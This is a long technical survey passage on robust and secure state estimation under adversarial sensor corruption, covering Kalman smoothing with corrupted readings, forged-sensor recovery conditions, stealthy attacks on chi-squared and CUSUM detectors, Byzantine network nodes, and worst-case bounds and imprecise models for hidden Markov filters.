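The detailed theorem behind this summary is weaker. Its $r$ is the width of the band, which grows like $(\log T)^{1.5}$ and has no factor $\eta$. The proof also bounds the distance between the two predictions and then uses the same bound for the difference between their squared errors. That difference involves the square of the distance, so the argument supports an excess of order $\eta(\log T)^3$.

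The oracle in the detailed theorem is also stronger than the offline one, because it receives the true reading at every time, even where the adversary replaced it. In the random walk, its average squared prediction error is 1.62. With a tenth of the readings corrupted, a filter that detected and skipped every corrupted reading would have an error of 1.74, so even perfect detection leaves some excess error over this oracle.

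### If the adversary chooses the times

The guarantee fails if the adversary can choose which readings to corrupt, even if the total number stays the same. Chen and colleagues show this with the random walk. The adversary corrupts $\eta T$ readings, all in the last $2\eta T$ steps. It simulates a second random walk that starts from the true state at the beginning of those steps, then replaces a random half of the readings in them with noisy readings of the simulated walk.

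The record now contains two random walks, each with half of the readings, and nothing in the data or the model distinguishes the real one. The best estimate is their midpoint, which is off by half the gap between them. After $k$ steps the expected squared gap is $2k$, so the expected squared error is at least $k/2$. Summing over the burst and dividing by $T$ gives an average squared error of about $\eta^2 T$.

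With 1% of 10,000 readings corrupted, the average squared error is at least 1, more than twice the clean smoother's 0.447. With 1% of a million readings corrupted, it is at least 100. The error grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the bound for corruption at random times grows only with $\log\log T$. If the times are random but $\eta = 1/2$, the adversary can use the same strategy over the entire sequence, which is why the theorem requires $\eta < 1/2$.

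The assumption that readings are corrupted at random times suits intermittent faults, interference and links that fail unpredictably, but it limits the theorem's use against deliberate attacks. An attacker who has broken into a system can usually choose when to act, and one who controls a particular sensor can forge its readings at every step, which calls for other methods.

### Other costs that no algorithm avoids

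Two further examples from Chen and colleagues show that parts of the offline bound are necessary. The first concerns the number of components. The state is drawn afresh at each step, with $F = 0$, $H = I$ and all variances equal to 1, and the adversary replaces the readings it controls with independent draws from the same distribution as the true ones. The oracle halves each clean reading and ignores the false ones. No other estimator can distinguish the two kinds, so it must give every reading the same weight, which is at best $(1-\eta)/(2-\eta)$. The resulting excess risk is about 0.047 per component at $\eta = 0.1$, and the total grows like $\eta n_x$.

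The second example has a very precise sensor that reads both components of a two-component state. After one step, the first component moves into the second position, so its starting value appears in two consecutive readings and never again. If the two readings disagree, no estimator can tell which is false. The loss divides errors by $\tau^2$, so the excess risk grows without limit as the sensor noise goes to zero. The bound must therefore include a ratio such as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Neither example produces the factor $\log\log T$.

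### From polynomial time to a usable filter

A polynomial running time does not guarantee that the method is practical. For 100 readings of a random walk, the path and the labels make up 200 unknowns. These form about 70 million different products of up to four factors, and each product has its own pseudo-average. The online version solves a programme of this kind again after every reading. Taken literally, the constants in the proof also require windows of more than a billion readings, even for the random walk. Chen and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, and their paper contains no experiments.

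Research on estimating the mean of a Gaussian from contaminated samples is more advanced than research on robust filtering. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) cites several algorithms whose running time is almost proportional to the amount of data. Those algorithms use many samples of one fixed quantity, whereas a filter gets one reading of each state.

The second-stage theorem holds for any first-stage estimate that stays within a known distance $r$ of the true readings. A smoother with an absolute or Student-t penalty, which runs in time proportional to $T$, could therefore replace the slower semidefinite programme in the first stage if someone proved such a bound for it.

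The later paper *RobustLDS* (Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi, 2026) addresses the same question for learning the dynamics instead of the state. It estimates the matrix $F$ from a single trajectory in which an adversary has altered the states recorded at $s$ of the $T$ times. There is no separate sensor noise. The adversary can change the recorded states to any values but must choose the times without looking at the data. $F$ and the labels are both unknown, just as the path and the labels are in the smoothing problem, so one of the paper's estimators alternates between fitting $F$ and relabelling the records as clean or corrupted. A corrupted record affects two of the transitions used to fit $F$, so the estimator uses a transition only if the records at both ends are labelled clean.

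For another estimator they prove that the error in $F$ is, up to logarithms, of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{n_x s}{T}},$$

where $k$ is the number of non-zero entries in $F$. The first term vanishes with more data. The second does not if a constant fraction of the records is false, and Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi think that it can probably be improved when only $F$ matters. Their theorem allows the false records to come in a burst, which is harmless here because the rest of the trajectory still reveals the dynamics. It does require the dynamics to contract, and the method discards records with unusually large values, much like the simple threshold. They tested the estimators on synthetic data.

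*System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) also concerns learning the dynamics, but there the noise or attack is in the disturbances that move the state. When the noise is independent with mean zero, the error of an estimator based on Huber's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

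## Attackers who control some of the sensors

An attacker who breaks into a sensor can forge its readings at every step until someone notices. If it is the only sensor, its readings then give no reliable information about the state. With several sensors, the uncompromised ones may be enough to determine the state, even though the designer does not know which they are.

Suppose there are $p$ sensors and, for now, no noise. The state follows $x_t = Fx_{t-1}$, and sensor $i$ reports $h_i x_t + a_t^i$, where $h_i$ is the $i$-th row of $H$. The term $a_t^i$ is always zero for an honest sensor and can take any value for a forged one. At most $s$ sensors are forged. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, assume that the set of forged sensors stays the same. They argue that taking over a sensor is slow compared with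 estimation, and that an attacker who controls a sensor has no reason to give it up. In the previous section, any reading could be false, but the attacker could not choose when.

### The 2s condition

Suppose two starting states, $x$ and $x'$, both explain the data, each with its own set of $s$ forged sensors. A sensor outside both sets is not forged under either explanation, so its readings fit both states and it does not respond to the difference $z = x - x'$. At most $2s$ sensors can therefore respond to $z$.

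The reverse also holds. If at most $2s$ sensors respond to some $z$, the attacker can split them into two groups of at most $s$. If the true state is 0 and the attacker makes the first group report what it would report for $z$, the data are the same as if the true state were $z$ and the attacker made the second group report zeros, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that exact recovery from $T$ readings per sensor is possible if and only if

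$$\bigl|\{\, i : h_i F^t z \neq 0 \text{ for some } t < T \,\}\bigr| > 2s \quad\text{for every } z \neq 0.$$

In other words, the state must stay observable after the removal of any $2s$ sensors.

Suppose three sensors each read a scalar state directly. All three respond to any change in the state, so the condition allows $s = 1$. If the readings are 5, 5 and 9, a state of 5 requires one forged sensor and a state of 9 requires two, so the state is 5. If two sensors may be forged, the same readings fit both states, and more readings do not help as long as the forged sensors keep agreeing with each other.

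The condition can never hold when half or more of the sensors are forged. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the largest possible value of $s$, which is 9 for 20 sensors, within $n$ time steps, where $n$ is the number of state components. Engineered systems can be exceptions because they have special structure. A velocity sensor does not respond to a constant shift in position, so correcting one forgery in a position-and-velocity model takes three position sensors, however many velocity sensors there are. In the paper's model of a power network, only one of 35 sensors measures a rotor angle, and the state is unobservable without it. The network therefore cannot withstand even one forgery in the worst case, and the simulations exempt that sensor from attack.

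Detecting a forgery is easier than correcting it. Detection requires only that the state stay observable after any $s$ sensors are removed, so two scalar sensors are enough to detect one forgery.

Checking the condition can require a rank calculation for every subset of sensors. If the eigenvalues of $F$ all have different magnitudes, it is enough to check that more than $2s$ sensors respond to each eigenvector. Fawzi and colleagues also show that a local controller with secure access to the state can almost always choose a feedback rule that changes the dynamics to give the largest possible $s$, while still placing the eigenvalues nearly anywhere.

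*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) applies the condition to safety monitors for learned controllers in mobile-phone networks. It points out that an estimate may get worse gradually as the number of forged sensors grows, but a safety guarantee that depends on the estimate fails all at once.

### Finding the forged sensors

The most direct algorithm searches for the smallest set of sensors whose forgery would explain the data. It succeeds whenever any method can, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With 60 sensors, up to 20 of them forged, there are about $8\times10^{15}$ possible sets.

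Fawzi and colleagues replace the count of forged sensors with a convex penalty. Let $Y_i$ be the vector of readings from sensor $i$, and $O_i x$ the vector it would report if the starting state were $x$. The estimate minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^p \|Y_i - O_i x\|.$$

This is the absolute penalty from robust smoothing, applied to a sensor's whole record instead of to each reading. It corrects $s$ forgeries if and only if, for every nonzero state, the responses of any $s$ sensors add up to less than those of the others. With three equal sensors, the condition holds for one forgery. If the first sensor instead reports three times the state, the condition fails, because 3 exceeds $1+1$. When the true state is 0 and the first sensor falsely reports 3, the penalty is 3 at the true state and 2 at the false state of 1. The subset search would still find the true state, as would the convex method if the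 first sensor were rescaled.

In simulations of a random system with 25 state components and 20 sensors, the convex method recovered the state in every trial with up to five forged sensors. In the power network, it succeeded in every trial with up to four forged sensors and in more than 90% of trials with up to twelve. The simulations chose the forged sensors and their values at random, so a deliberate attacker could do more damage.

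Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014), in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, keep the exact problem but search it more efficiently. A logic solver proposes which sensors are unattacked, and a least-squares fit checks whether their readings agree. If they do not, the algorithm looks for a small group of sensors that conflict and adds the rule that at least one of them is forged. With readings of 5, 5 and 9, the solver first proposes that all three sensors are unattacked. The fit fails, and the algorithm finds that sensors 1 and 3 conflict. If the solver then proposes that sensor 1 is forged, the algorithm finds that sensors 2 and 3 also conflict. Only sensor 3 can account for both conflicts with one forgery.

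A conflicting group never needs more than $p - 2s + 1$ sensors. In tests with 60 sensors, rules from these small groups cut the number of proposals by a factor of about 50, compared with ruling out one proposal at a time. The worst-case limit on proposals hardly changes and is about $8\times10^{15}$ for 20 possible forgeries. The method was also faster than the convex one, which sometimes returned the wrong state. Half of the sensors were forged in that comparison. No method can withstand that many forgeries if the false readings are coordinated, so the attacks in the test must have been weaker.

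These algorithms work on a window of readings. According to the survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), the theory for windows is well established, but the design of estimators that update with each reading is still an open area. Even forged sensors with constant offsets are difficult. The designer can add the offsets to the state, but if $F$ has an eigenvalue of 1, the enlarged state is unobservable. In the random walk, for example, raising the state by 1 and lowering every offset by 1 leaves all the readings unchanged. The estimator therefore has to use the fact that most offsets are zero, for example by shrinking its estimates of them towards zero at each step. According to the survey, convergence proofs for one family of such methods cover only systems with periodic behaviour, and a full analysis with noise does not yet exist.

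### What survives noise

Noise makes honest sensors disagree slightly, so small forgeries can pass as noise. Suppose each honest reading of the scalar state is off by at most $\delta$. The estimator can average any two readings within $2\delta$ of each other. At least one of them is honest, so the estimate is within $2\delta$ of the state, whatever the forged sensor reports.

Shoukry and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for general systems. Their proof contains a slip, since it uses $\|a+b\|^2 \ge \|a\|^2 - \|b\|^2$, which is false in general. Repairing it changes a constant from 2 to 4 and gives

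$$\|\hat x - x\|^2 \le 2\,\bar o\,\Bigl(1 + \frac{4}{1-\Delta}\Bigr)\,\|\Psi\|^2.$$

Here $\|\Psi\|^2$ bounds the noise energy in the window, $\bar o$ measures how much a least-squares fit amplifies noise, and $\Delta$ is the largest share of the information about any direction that $s$ sensors can supply. The condition on $2s$ sensors guarantees that $\Delta$ is less than 1. The bound does not depend on the values the attacker injects. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (Gootzen and Chong, 2026) proves an error bound with the same property for a class of nonlinear systems with irregular sampling times, as long as fewer than half of the sensors are forged, and demonstrates the estimator on a low-voltage power grid.

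*Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) handles Gaussian noise by running a separate Kalman filter for every set of $p-s$ sensors. After a long window, it chooses a set in which each sensor's average squared residual is no larger than Kalman theory predicts, plus a small tolerance. Any such set contains at least one honest sensor. That sensor's residual is the filter's error plus the sensor's noise, which is independent of the error because the attacker cannot foresee it. A small average squared residual therefore implies a small average squared error.

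The resulting average error is at most that of a Kalman filter with the worst set of $p-s$ honest sensors, up to the tolerance. No method can guarantee less, because the attacker can make the forged sensors report only zeros. In the random walk with three sensors of noise variance 1, the error variance is 0.264 if all three are known to be honest and 0.366 with two. The method has the larger error even when nobody attacks, because it always leaves out one sensor. It also needs 15,504 filters for 20 sensors with five forgeries. The guarantee covers an average over the window, so the error at a single step can be much larger. The method also can't choose the set until the window ends.

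### Attacks that avoid detection

If too many sensors are forged for recovery, the designer can still hope to detect the attack. The usual method, which *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) sets out, is the chi-squared test on the Kalman filter's innovations. It computes

$$g_t = e_t^\top S^{-1} e_t$$

and raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold. Without an attack, $g_t$ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors, which gives the threshold for any chosen rate of false alarms.

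In the random walk with one sensor, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm whenever the innovation exceeds 4.17 in absolute value. An attacker who knows the filter can choose each reading to keep the innovation just under this limit. This moves the estimate by almost 2.6 in the same direction at every step without raising an alarm. After 100 steps, the estimate is off by about 260.

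*False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies attackers who control some of the sensors and try to destabilise a system without triggering its failure detector. *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2016) treats the attacker's task as a control problem, with the chi-squared test as a constraint.

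Uncompromised sensors restrict such attacks, because an error in a direction they measure shows up in their innovations. In a stable system, old errors also fade. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) cites proofs that undetected attacks can make a Kalman filter's error unbounded only if the system is unstable and the compromised sensors meet a condition on the system's unstable directions. The random walk behaves like an unstable system here, since its errors never fade. Authenticating an occasional reading helps because the attacker cannot alter it. After ten steps of the attack above, one authenticated reading would give an innovation of about 26, or 16 standard deviations.

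The chi-squared test uses one time step at a time, while CUSUM accumulates evidence over time. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares the two. If an attacker shifts each innovation by half a standard deviation, the chi-squared test's alarm rate rises only from 1% to 2%, while the estimate drifts by 0.5 per step. But the sum of 100 innovations is five standard deviations from zero. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) bounds the errors that an attacker can cause while keeping the alarm rate exactly normal, and redesigns the estimator's gain to make the bound smaller.

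### Limits for every possible test

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines stealthiness in a way that doesn't depend on a particular detection test. An attack is $\varepsilon$-stealthy if, for every detector whose chance of missing the attack always stays below some fixed level less than 1, the false-alarm probability after $t$ readings falls no faster than about $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0088$, such a detector needs about 520 readings to bring the false-alarm probability down to 1%. The definition implies that the relative entropy between the readings with and without the attack is at most $\varepsilon$ per step in the long run.

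Their attacker alters the commands sent to the system and leaves the readings alone. The variance of the innovation is then the prediction error's variance plus the sensor noise, so the attacker cannot increase the error without also increasing the innovation. Multiplying the innovation's variance by $k$ costs the same relative entropy as it does for a single Gaussian noise term. For one sensor that reads a scalar state directly, the prediction error variance $\tilde P$ under attack therefore satisfies

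$$\tilde P \le P^- + S\,(k-1), \qquad k - 1 - \ln k = 2\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ is the solution that is at least 1. In the random walk, the bound is 2.14 for $\varepsilon = 0.0088$ and 3.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 1.62 without an attack. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the attack does no harm at all. Bai and colleagues construct an attack that reaches the bound for a broad class of systems, and the attacker needs to know only the system's parameters and the intended commands.

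They remark that their framework extends to attacks on readings, but this bound does not. An attacker who controls the random walk's only sensor can simulate another walk and report noisy readings of it at every step, as in the burst attack of the previous section. These false readings have exactly the nominal distribution, so no test can detect them, however far the real and simulated states drift apart.

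The definition is also lenient over long periods, because any attack with a positive detection rate $\varepsilon$ can eventually become obvious. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) uses a stricter definition, under which an attack is stealthy only if the probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed attack add up to at least $1-\varepsilon$ for every detector at all times. A blind guess gives a sum of 1.

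### Dishonest nodes

So far, one computer has received every reading. In distributed estimation, each node of a network has its own sensors and exchanges estimates with its neighbours to estimate the whole state. A compromised node, called Byzantine, can send false estimates as well as false readings, and it can send different values to different neighbours. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Observers for LTI Systems* (Mitra and Sundaram, 2018) considers Byzantine nodes that know the dynamics and the whole network. It derives limits that apply to every algorithm and gives an algorithm that provably recovers the state.

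The number of dishonest nodes in the whole network matters less than the number next to any one honest node. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) therefore describes methods for an $f$-local attacker, who controls at most $f$ neighbours of each honest node. The main approach splits the state into components that evolve separately. A node estimates a component directly if its own sensors can observe it. Otherwise, it collects its neighbours' estimates, discards the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. If $f=1$ and the neighbours report 5.0, 5.1 and 900, the node keeps 5.1. Each remaining value lies between two honest values, so dishonest neighbours cannot pull the average outside the honest range.

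A node needs at least $2f+1$ neighbours for this to work, which matches the count in the $2s$ condition. Information about a component also has to spread from the nodes that see it to all the others. The check for this starts with the nodes that see the component and repeatedly adds any node with at least $2f+1$ neighbours already in the group. If the group grows to include the whole network, the filtering method works. This check takes polynomial time, unlike checking the $2s$ condition in general.

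Networks can be protected in ways other than adding links. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) studies networks where some nodes are secure and the rest are of several types, for example with different hardware, and the attacker can compromise only one type. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) proposes protecting the messages between nodes with partial channel coding.

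## Worst-case bounds for hidden Markov models

An attacker who controls the random walk's only sensor can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A discrete chain limits the damage because each transition step pulls the state probabilities back from 0 and 1. With two states, a short calculation gives the exact worst case for any number of forged readings.

### Two states

Let $o_t$ be the odds of state 1 against state 2 after the reading at time $t$, and let $L(y) = b_1(y)/b_2(y)$. Dividing the forward recursion for state 1 by the one for state 2 gives

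$$o_t = L(y_t)\,g(o_{t-1}), \qquad g(o) = \frac{a_{11}\,o + a_{21}}{a_{12}\,o + a_{22}}.$$

The slope of $g$ has the same sign as $a_{11}+a_{22}-1$, so $g$ is increasing when the states tend to persist. Lower odds before a step then always lead to lower odds after it. An opponent who wants the lowest final odds therefore needs only the lowest odds at each earlier step, for each number of forgeries used so far. Let $\ell_t(j)$ be the lowest odds at time $t$ when at most $j$ of the first $t$ readings are forged, and let $L_{\min}$ be the smallest value of $L$ over all symbols. Then

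$$\ell_t(j) = \min\bigl\{\,L(y_t)\,g(\ell_{t-1}(j)),\;\; L_{\min}\,g(\ell_{t-1}(j-1))\,\bigr\}.$$

The first option leaves the reading unchanged, and the second forges it. For 100 readings and up to five forgeries, the recursion takes about 600 steps, while there are 75 million ways to choose five readings. Replacing the minima with maxima gives the highest odds. If the states tend to alternate, $g$ is decreasing, so the lowest odds at one step come from the highest odds at the previous step, and the algorithm must track both.

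In the valve example, the valve stays in its current position with probability 0.9 at each step and the sensor is right 80% of the time, so $L$ is 4 for an "open" report and 1/4 for a "shut" report. After a long run of "open" reports, the odds that the valve is open settle at 27.1, the positive root of $o^2 - 27o - 4 = 0$, which is a probability of 0.964. The table shows what happens if the opponent forges the most recent reports.

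| Forged final readings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the valve is open | 0.964 | 0.629 | 0.276 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| The same, after one more correct reading | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.653 | 0.475 | 0.400 | 0.371 |

The opponent's best choice here is to forge the latest readings. Each forgery lowers the log-odds by $\ln 16$, and every later transition step shrinks that shift by at least a fifth, so an old forgery has less effect than a new one. With three or more symbols, changing some readings has more effect than changing others, and the recursion finds the best combination.

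The worst case for smoothing can also be computed exactly. The ratio $r_t = \beta_t(1)/\beta_t(2)$ follows a similar backward recursion, which is also increasing when the states persist. The smoothed odds are $o_t r_t$, so the worst case is the smallest product over all ways of dividing the forgeries between the readings up to time $t$ and those after it. In the middle of a long run of "open" reports, the smoothed probability is 0.995. It falls to 0.920 with one forgery, 0.721 with two and 0.366 with three. It therefore takes three forgeries to make the wrong state more probable, compared with two for the filter.

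The same calculation can start from the received readings, which are all a designer sees. If at most $k$ readings are false, the correct sequence differs from the received one in at most $k$ places, so the lowest and highest odds over all such changes enclose the posterior odds that the correct readings would have given. For example, after a long run of "open" followed by two reports of "shut", the filter gives a probability of 0.276 that the valve is open. If up to two readings may be forged, the bounds on that probability are 0.053 and 0.964.

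### More states

With three or more states, the odds between two of them after a transition depend on the probabilities of all the others. No single earlier posterior is then the worst, and the recursion no longer works. Hilbert's projective metric still gives a bound. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with no zero entries, it is

$$d(p,q) = \ln \max_{i,j} \frac{p_i\,q_j}{p_j\,q_i},$$

the logarithm of the largest factor by which the odds between any two states differ.

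As with the two valve filters that started from different beliefs, a reading that both filters receive leaves the distance between them unchanged. If one of them receives a forged symbol instead, the distance grows by at most

$$D = \ln \max_{i,j,k,l} \frac{b_i(k)\,b_j(l)}{b_j(k)\,b_i(l)}.$$

A transition matrix with no zero entries shrinks the distance. By a theorem of Birkhoff, it multiplies it by at most

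$$\tau = \tanh\frac{\Delta}{4}, \qquad \Delta = \ln \max_{i,j,k,l}\frac{a_{ik}\,a_{jl}}{a_{il}\,a_{jk}}.$$

Adding up the contributions of the forged times $s$ gives

$$d(p_t, p_t^*) \;\le\; D\sum_{s} \tau^{\,t-s} \;\le\; \frac{D}{1-\tau},$$

where $p_t^*$ is the posterior from the correct readings. The bound is finite even if every reading is forged.

For the valve, $D = \ln 16$ and $\tau = 0.8$. The bound is exact for one forged final reading. For two, it allows the odds to change by a factor of 147, which would take the probability from 0.964 to 0.156, although the true worst case is 0.276. If every reading is forged, it allows a factor of about a million, and the true figure is 737. Much of this slack comes from applying the factor $\tau$ to large distances, which shrink faster. Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, show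 that the contraction holds for the hyperbolic tangent of the distance:

$$\tanh\frac{d_{\text{after}}}{4} \le \tau\,\tanh\frac{d_{\text{before}}}{4}.$$

With this version, the limit for the valve is exactly 737. They also derive a sharp bound on how much two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any event. The odds of the event can differ by a factor of at most $e^d$, so its probabilities can differ by at most $\tanh(d/4)$. One forged report can therefore change the valve's filtered probability by at most 0.6, whatever came before it. The extreme case is a change from 0.8 to 0.2.

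The bound is much weaker for the three-state model that Caballero and colleagues attacked. With $e^D$ about 140,000 and $\tau$ equal to 0.892, one forged symbol could change a probability by up to 0.995, and the bound falls below 0.1 only after 21 correct readings. The filter actually recovers faster than this. When a symbol 1 replaces the 6 and two correct readings follow, the filter gives state 2 a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.94, a change of 0.37 compared with a bound of 0.79.

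Most earlier work used the Hilbert metric to study errors in the initial distribution. *Exponential stability for nonlinear filtering* (Atar and Zeitouni, 1997) bounds the rate at which a filter forgets its initial distribution, and *Exponential contractions and robustness for approximate Wonham filters* (2023) gives an explicit rate for chains in continuous time. *Stability and uniform approximation of nonlinear filters using the Hilbert metric* (Le Gland and Oudjane, 2004) also covers errors in the state and observation models. These errors are closer to forgery, since a forged reading has the same effect as a wrong emission factor at one step.

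The argument has two weak points. If readings are Gaussian, $D$ is infinite, although the next transition still brings the distance down to at most $\Delta$. *On the Projective Geometry of Kalman Filter* (2015) connects the metric to the convergence of the Kalman filter's covariance, but this does not bound the effect of a forged Gaussian reading. Zeros in the transition matrix can also make $\Delta$ infinite, in which case a single step may not shrink the distance at all. *Forgetting of the initial distribution for non-ergodic Hidden Markov Chains* calls this approach's conditions on the transitions stringent.

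Robust weights on the readings can provide the missing limit on $D$. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* proves that, for its weighted model, the probability of each state path over a batch of contaminated readings stays between $1/(1+e^{C})$ and $1/(1+e^{-C})$ for some finite $C$. The batch therefore has a finite influence on the inferred path.

### Sets of transition and emission probabilities

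An imprecise hidden Markov model replaces each row of the transition and emission tables with a set of possible rows. A common choice is the set of all mixtures that give weight $1-\varepsilon$ to the nominal row and weight $\varepsilon$ to any distribution. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ for the valve's sensor, the probability of a correct report lies between 0.76 and 0.81, and an "open" report multiplies the odds by between 3.17 and 4.26. Because $g$ is increasing, using the lowest factor at every step gives the lowest odds. After a long run of "open", the probability that the valve is open lies between 0.952 and 0.967, and one "shut" report lowers this range to 0.593–0.686.

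If we instead let any one reading take any value, the range after the same "shut" report is 0.276 to 0.964. The imprecise model allows every emission probability to be slightly wrong, but a false report is still unlikely under it, so it suits a designer who is unsure of the probability tables more than one who faces an attacker.

*An Efficient Algorithm for Estimating State Sequences in Imprecise Hidden Markov Models* (De Bock and de Cooman, 2014) extends decoding to such sets. One state sequence dominates another if it is more probable, given the readings, under every model in the set. The paper's algorithm, EstiHMM, returns all the maximal sequences, meaning those that no other sequence dominates. If every set contains a single distribution, EstiHMM returns the Viterbi path and any sequences tied with it.

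The algorithm uses a version of the Viterbi principle: the tail of a maximal sequence must be maximal, given the state before it. Working backwards, it extends the surviving tails by one state and discards any that is less probable than a rival even when its own probabilities are as high as the sets allow and the rival's are as low as possible. De Bock and de Cooman assume only that, once the current state is known, earlier states and readings do not change the bounds on what follows. This is weaker than independence, so it allows more joint models and produces more maximal sequences, but it makes the exact calculation fast. The running time grows with the square of the sequence length, the cube of the number of states and, roughly, the number of maximal sequences.

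The number of maximal sequences can grow rapidly with the contamination level. For a two-state chain with 100 readings, a contamination level of 2% gave 5 maximal sequences in 0.2 seconds, and 5% gave 764 in 32 seconds. At 10%, De Bock and de Cooman stopped the program after 30 minutes. The program cannot return just the best few, because the maximal sequences have no ranking. Choosing the one with the highest guaranteed probability would give a single answer, but De Bock and de Cooman (2011), in *State sequence prediction in imprecise hidden Markov models*, report that this seems much harder to compute.

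They tested EstiHMM on 200 words of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, 63 of them corrupted by simulated scanning errors. They estimated the model's probabilities, and the bounds on them, from another 1,018 words. Viterbi decoding gave the right word 157 times but changed 5 correctly scanned words to wrong ones. EstiHMM's answers included the right word 172 times and never left out a word that had been scanned correctly. EstiHMM gave a single answer for 155 words, always the same as Viterbi's. For the other 45, its set contained the right word 84% of the time, compared with 51% for Viterbi. For example, when the scanner read QUANTO as OUANTO, Viterbi chose DUANTO and EstiHMM returned CUANTO, DUANTO, FUANTO and QUANTO. A longer list naturally contains the right answer more often. The more useful finding is that multiple answers indicated a likely scanning error. The scanner had misread 82% of those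 45 words, compared with 17% of the rest.

### Interval models for safety monitoring

Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, use sets of models to warn of danger, such as a vehicle crossing the runway as an aircraft lands. Their monitor takes noisy readings and returns the highest probability of a safety violation within a fixed number of steps, over all hidden Markov models whose transition probabilities lie within given intervals. If the true model is one of these, this probability is never lower than the one computed from the true model.

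To compute the risk, the method copies every state for each time step and turns the choice of probabilities within the intervals into a decision problem, which it solves in polynomial time. The copies let the worst-case probabilities change from step to step, so the computed risk is at least as high as it would be if the probabilities were fixed.

The intervals start out very wide and shrink as the algorithm samples runs of the system in which it can see the states. It takes more samples around readings for which the lowest and highest risks are still far apart. In a benchmark where one robot tracks another, a monitor based on an ordinary learned model underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval monitor almost never did. The interval monitor did underestimate the risk in a game of snakes and ladders where the learner could not see some of the state variables,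 which breaks the condition for the guarantee. On another benchmark, each estimate took 20 milliseconds with the interval monitor and 1.8 with the ordinary model. Learning on the largest benchmark, with 21,520 states, did not finish in 12 hours. As with EstiHMM, the guarantee covers only errors in the model, so a forged reading can still make the monitor report too little risk.

### Weighing models by how well they fit

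A hard set treats every model inside it as equally credible. Cohen (2016), in *Uncertainty and filtering of hidden Markov models in discrete time*, replaces it with a penalty $\alpha(Q)$ that is larger for less plausible models $Q$, and evaluates a quantity $\xi$ by

$$\mathcal{E}(\xi) = \sup_Q\,\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\xi] - \alpha(Q)\bigr\}.$$

Such a rule is called a nonlinear expectation. If every penalty is either zero or infinite, the rule gives the worst case over the models with zero penalty. Otherwise the penalty can depend on the data, for example through the likelihood of the readings under each model. Suppose one model gives a 10% chance that the valve is shut, and another gives 60% but makes the readings a quarter as likely. If the penalty is 0.2 times the log-likelihood ratio, the second model's value is $0.6 - 0.28 = 0.32$. This is larger than the first model's 0.1, so the robust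 value is 0.32. It would be 0.6 if neither model were penalized.

Cohen shows how to update the penalty along with the filter, so the range of plausible posteriors changes with each reading. The penalty is hard to compute because it is a function over all the distributions the filter might have reached. With ten states, these distributions form a nine-dimensional space, and unknown parameters add more dimensions. Cohen therefore studies approximations.

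Allan uses the same kind of penalty in continuous time. The user supplies only an opinion of how reasonable different parameter values are. Allan criticises pure minimax filters because they may do poorly under realistic conditions and never learn the true parameters. Allan's filter changes continuously with the path of the observations, which protects it against small errors in them. This does not protect it against gross forgeries, because the penalty depends on the observations, and an attacker who forges enough of them can make a false model look plausible.

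### Minimax estimation in the 1990s

Dey and Marcus (1998), in *A Framework for Mixed Estimation of Hidden Markov Models*, adapted the game behind H-infinity filtering to discrete chains. An opponent picks the whole state path and pays for improbable transitions and for the distance between each reading and the level $h(x)$ that the state should produce. The estimator chooses its current estimate to minimise

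$$\max_{x_{0:t}}\Bigl[\tfrac12\sum_{s=0}^{t}\|x_s-\hat x_s\|^2 + \ln \pi_{x_0} + \tfrac1\mu\Bigl(\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ln a_{x_{s-1}x_s} - \sum_{s=0}^{t}\|y_s-h(x_s)\|^2\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

The maximum over paths can be computed with a recursion like Viterbi's, which adds past estimation errors to the score and takes about as much computation. When $\mu$ is small, the opponent's costs dominate, and the estimate is the last state of the lowest-cost path. The mixed estimator considers only the states that keep a worst-case cost of this kind below zero, and picks the one with the smallest ordinary expected error.

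Dey and Marcus simulated a chain with ten states at levels 1 to 10. The ordinary filter's average squared error over 1,000 steps was 3.36, and they report that the minimax filter did better when the noise was bounded. But they bounded the noise by cutting off a Gaussian at five standard deviations, which affects about one reading in 1.7 million. With noise this close to Gaussian, no filter can do better on average than the one that minimises expected squared error. When they generated uniform noise but the filter assumed Gaussian noise, the ordinary filter repeatedly violated the worst-case constraint and the mixed filter always met it, as its design requires. The method is also vulnerable to gross errors because it uses the squared distance to the reading. For example, a reading of 100 favours state 10 over state 1 by $1701/\mu$.

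### Margins in decoding

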